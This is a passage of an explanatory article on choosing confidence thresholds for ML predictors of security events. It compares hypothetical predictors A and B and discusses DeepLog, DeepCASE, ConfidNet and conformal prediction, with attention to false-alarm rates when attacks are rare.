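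Franc and colleagues proved that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system acts on the guesses least likely to be wrong, up to some cut-off, and may have to choose at random among guesses exactly at the cut-off. The scores only need to rank the guesses correctly by probability of error. The operator can then set the cut-off from past outcomes, without recalibrating the scores.

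Trying every possible threshold gives a curve of error rate against coverage. These are some of its points for A and B.

| Act on scores of at least | A: coverage | A: error rate | B: coverage | B: error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18.8% | 100% | 18.8% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 18.0% | 98% | 18.0% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 9.1% | 95% | 16.9% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 1.0% | 90% | 15.7% |

No threshold brings B's error rate below 15.7%. To act on only 40% of guesses, B's operator would have to pick 4,000 of the 9,000 tied guesses at random, and about 627 of them would be wrong, compared with 40 for A at the same coverage.

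*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best one possible for a given accuracy a. A perfect ordering would place every right guess ahead of every wrong one, so the error rate would be zero up to a coverage of a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. For B at 90% coverage, that would be 9.8%. Real predictors fall short partly because some events are unpredictable, and no method can close that part of the gap. The rest comes from weak models, poorly ordered scores, small test samples, imperfect training and changes in the data.

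Their experiments confirm that recalibration does little for the curve. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of three networks but hardly changed the gap, while averaging five networks narrowed it the most. The gap widened when they distorted photographs or tested a cancer detector on images from a different hospital. The researchers advise against corrections that sort scores into a few bins, because guesses in the same bin get the same score and can't be ranked.

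### A and B at the volume of Tiresias

Suppose A and B each made one guess for every event in the Tiresias data, which averaged 131 million events a day.

| Per day | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among all guesses | 24.6 million | 24.6 million |
| Errors that a threshold of 0.5 catches | 1.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Guesses acted on at 0.9 | 52.4 million | 117.9 million |
| Errors among them | 0.5 million | 18.5 million |

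Predictors A and B are identical below a score of 0.5, and a threshold there catches only 6% of either one's errors. At 0.9, acting on B's guesses causes about 35 times as many errors as acting on A's.

The threshold of 0.9 that gives A its low error rate also holds back 78.6 million guesses a day, and 54.5 million of them are right. Analysts could not check even a small part of the guesses held back. In a 2019 Cisco survey cited in the DeepCASE paper discussed below, organizations investigated only about half of their alerts, and 41% of the organizations received more than 10,000 a day. At such volumes, holding back a guess usually means doing nothing, so r in Chow's rule is the harm from attacks that the system could have stopped, not the cost of an analyst's time.

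The operator of a predictor like B can compare predictions that all score near one by other measures, for example the gap between the two largest logits. In *Confidence estimation of classification based on the distribution of the neural network*, Taha, Hennig and Knoth (2022) divided that gap by the absolute value of the two logits' sum and looked for the threshold that lets only 10% of a model's errors through. The threshold was 0.99 for a model that extracts relations from text and 0.78 for an image classifier, although both had an F1 of 0.92, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another.

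Dividing by the sum also makes the measure sensitive to shifts in the logits that don't affect the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit would lower the measure from 0.62 to 0.12 in the four-event example, but would not change the plain gap.

Taha and colleagues found that a threshold stayed the same on random samples of the test set, and they conclude that it depends on the model and not on the data. These samples all come from the same source, so the experiment doesn't show whether the threshold would hold for data collected later.

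### Flagging events that had a low probability

So far, the operator has used the predictor to anticipate the next event. Many security systems instead wait for the event and raise an alarm if the predictor had given it a low probability. They use that probability rather than the confidence score.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a recurrent network, trained on log entries from normal operation, to predict the kind of the next entry from the previous ten. It flags an entry if its kind is not among the g most probable, where g is 9 by default. The researchers suggest setting g to the largest number of ways the program's normal workflow can branch.

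A rule based on rank is safer than a cut-off on probability for an overconfident network, because scaling up the logits changes the probabilities but not their order. In the four-event example, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, so a cut-off of 0.01 flags none of the events. If further training triples the logits, the login's probability rises from 0.90 to 0.9998 and the same cut-off flags the other three events. A top-g rule gives the same result in both cases.

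The top-g rule also has weaknesses. When one event is nearly certain, a top-9 rule still accepts eight others to which the network assigns almost no probability. When 20 events are equally likely, it flags 11 of them, though none is unusual. A probability cut-off of 0.01 would handle both cases correctly if the probabilities were accurate.

With predictor B, a cut-off of 0.01 would flag far too many events. Whenever B assigns 0.99 to a guess that turns out wrong, it has assigned at most 0.01 to the event that actually occurred. The system would therefore flag at least 14% of all events, or 18.5 million a day in the illustration above.

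Du and colleagues tested DeepLog on more than 11 million normal log entries from a distributed file system that produces 29 kinds of entry. Its top prediction was correct for 88.9% of them, so flagging every wrong prediction would have caused more than 1.2 million false alarms. The actual entry was among its top five predictions 99.8% of the time.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

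DeepLog's main test grouped the file system's log entries into sessions and flagged a session if any entry in it was abnormal. With g = 9, it flagged 833 of 553,366 normal sessions, or 0.15%, and missed 619 of 15,200 abnormal ones. About 95% of the sessions it flagged were abnormal.

That figure depends on how common abnormal sessions are. If a share s of sessions is abnormal, the system detects a share d of those, and it flags a share f of normal sessions, then the share of alarms that are real is

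s · d / [s · d + (1 − s) · f]

The table keeps DeepLog's detection rate (96%) and false-alarm rate (0.15%) and changes only s.

| Abnormal sessions | Real alarms per million sessions | False alarms per million sessions | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7%, as in the test | 25,600 | 1,470 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 960 | 1,500 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.6% |

In the last row, an analyst would examine about 150 false alarms for each real one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 150. Better calibration alone cannot achieve this, because harmless events can also be rare, and an accurate predictor gives those low probabilities too.

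False alarms also become more common when normal behaviour changes. In logs from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer, many kinds of entry occur only during certain periods. After training on the first 1% of the normal entries, DeepLog flagged 40.1% of normal entries as anomalous. The rate fell to 1.7% when it also learned from corrections, but the experiment assumed that a user reported every false alarm.

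An operator who cannot review every alarm can rank the events by score and start with the lowest-scored. The insider-threat study by Lopez and Sartipi tested this on two users' logins. Five of the ten lowest-scored predictions for one user coincided with simulated attacks, as did two of the ten for the other. Attacks made up 36 of the first user's 44,150 logins and 33 of the second's 55,549, so they were several hundred times more common among the ten lowest-scored predictions than among all logins.

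The researchers had selected these users partly because their records contained attacks. The full data cover more than 12,000 users, and reviewing ten logins for each would take over 120,000 reviews, most for users nobody had attacked.

Their ranking also used the confidence score, which is the probability of the predicted login, so it cannot find attacks that occurred when the network gave a different login a high score. Ranking by the probability of the actual login would cover these attacks as well as those that occurred when the network had low confidence. That is the more sensible choice for a predictor like Tiresias, which almost never gives a low confidence score.

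### How DeepCASE handles sequences it cannot explain

DeepCASE, which groups similar alert sequences for analysts, uses low probabilities to decide what the analysts should handle themselves. Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues (2022) train its network to predict each event from up to ten earlier ones on the same machine, and use label smoothing to limit overconfidence.

The network also gives each earlier event a weight that indicates how much it matters. If the actual event has a low probability, DeepCASE searches for the weights that maximize that probability. Because the event has already happened, the search looks for an explanation rather than a forecast. If the probability is still below the original threshold of 0.2, the sequence goes to an analyst. The search raised the share of events that reached 0.2 from 86% to 92%.

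The test data contained 10.5 million events from 20 organizations over five months. In the first month, 94% of sequences fell into 1,642 groups, and the researchers assumed that an analyst would check ten sequences from each group. In the following months, DeepCASE handled 87% of sequences automatically. Counting the sequences that still needed an analyst, the workload fell by 91%.

The automatic labels rarely understated a risk. Of 12,878 events from attacks, DeepCASE labelled 12,870 as attacks and the other eight as high risk. It overstated risks much more often. Only about 3,400 (2.3%) of the 150,600 events it labelled high risk belonged in that category, although 91% of all its labels were right. High-risk events were so rare that the small share of harmless events DeepCASE mislabelled greatly outnumbered them.

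Sending doubtful sequences to analysts offers some protection against attackers who try to hide among other events. When van Ede and colleagues replaced half of the ten preceding events with random ones, the share of sequences that DeepCASE could not place rose from 20% to 36%. When they replaced all ten, it was 98%. A disguised attack would often reach an analyst, but an attacker could use the same method to overload the analysts.

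### Training a second model to detect errors

When the confidence score does not separate right guesses from wrong ones, a second model may do it better. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) proposes ConfidNet, a network that estimates the probability the original network assigned to the correct class. The guess must be right if that assigned probability is above 1/2, and wrong if it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. In between, it could be either.

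The actual class is unknown at prediction time, so ConfidNet estimates that class's probability from the original network's internal signals. It learns from examples with known answers by minimizing the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. The original network stays fixed, so its predictions do not change. In tests on photographs, handwritten digits and street scenes, ConfidNet detected errors better than the confidence score, Monte Carlo dropout and a method based on distances to training examples.

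ConfidNet would have few errors to learn from if the network had memorized its training data. Held-out data avoids this problem, and a security-event predictor gets more of it with every new event. An operator could train a small model on past guesses to predict which are wrong, with the guessed event, the machine, the time of day and the gap between the leading logits as inputs. Suppose this model split B's 9,000 guesses at 0.99 into a group of 5,000 with 100 errors and a group of 4,000 with 1,310 errors. The operator could then act on half of all guesses with an error rate of 2%, which is not possible with any threshold on the original scores.

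Franc and colleagues later generalized the idea with two ways to learn such a score for any classifier, one of which directly minimizes a close approximation of the area under the error–coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot use a second model to test the network's own score. If the second model predicts errors better, the network's score misses useful information. A failure detector can become much less useful when the data change, as happened when Damani and colleagues tested an error-detecting model on unfamiliar questions.

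### Predicting a set of events

A system can make a less specific prediction instead of acting on a doubtful guess or discarding it. Davis gives the example of a vehicle classifier that requires 90% confidence. It scores "Toyota sedan" at 61%, "sedan" at 84% and "car" at 98%, so it answers "car". A security system could likewise predict "some Shellshock attempt" when it cannot identify which one, although few of Tiresias's errors were near misses of this kind.

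Where there are no natural categories, Davis suggests adding events, most probable first, until their total probability exceeds the target. This works only if the whole distribution is calibrated, because overconfident probabilities would reach the target with too few events.

Conformal prediction avoids that requirement by setting the size of the set from past outcomes. To get sets that contain the actual event 90% of the time, an operator can take 999 past predictions and list the probability each gave to the event that happened. The cut-off is the 100th lowest value in the list. For a new prediction, the set contains every event whose probability is at least that high.

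If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its actual event is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the cut-off at most 10% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.03, the set in the four-event example would contain the login, the directory traversal and the Struts exploit, but not the WordPress download.

Overconfidence does not break this guarantee, but it can make the sets too large to be useful. B's best guess is right 81.2% of the time, and its errors at scores of 0.80 or lower account for another 4.7% of cases. To reach 90%, the sets must also include the true event in some cases where B gave a wrong guess a score of 0.99, so the cut-off cannot be above 0.01. When B gives its best guess a score of 0.40, as many as 60 other events could meet that cut-off.

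The same method can limit false alarms. If the past predictions all come from normal operation, an operator can choose a cut-off that flags at most 0.1% of normal events. With 131 million events a day, that would still allow about 131,000 false alarms a day.

The guarantee no longer holds when the new data differ from the old, for example after a software patch or a change in attackers' methods. Successive events on the same machine can also violate the guarantee's assumption, because they are not interchangeable with events from other machines. An exploit that the predictor does not know can never be in the set.

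The guarantee, even when it holds, is only an average over all cases. The sets could miss a rare exploit every time and still contain the actual event in 90% of cases. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single event, which are the ones a system would most likely act on. For example, if 80% of the sets have one event and miss 12% of the time, and the larger sets miss 2% of the time, the overall miss rate is still 10%.

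### Checks before trusting a threshold

An operator should start with a recent sample of guesses with known outcomes and plot separate histograms of the scores for right and wrong guesses, with narrow bins near one. The plots should use unrounded scores or logit gaps. If the two histograms have the same shape, the score cannot separate wrong guesses from right ones, and moving the threshold will not help.

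Next, the operator can compare the average score with the accuracy. This would expose a mismatch like the one Davis cites, in which a US Air Force target-recognition algorithm was right 25% of the time but 90% confident. Even if the two figures agree, the operator still has to count the errors above the proposed threshold, because those lead directly to wrong actions. If there are none, the 3/n limit gives the highest plausible error rate.

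The operator should repeat the count for each kind of guessed event, starting with those where a wrong action would do the most harm. If there are too few past guesses of one kind to judge, it is safer to send events of that kind to an analyst whatever their score.

Finally, the operator should test the threshold on data from a later period than the data used to choose it. Tiresias's precision varied so much between test dates that one good week is not enough to validate a threshold. The operator can repeat the same counts every week on the guesses the system acted on to see when the threshold needs to change.
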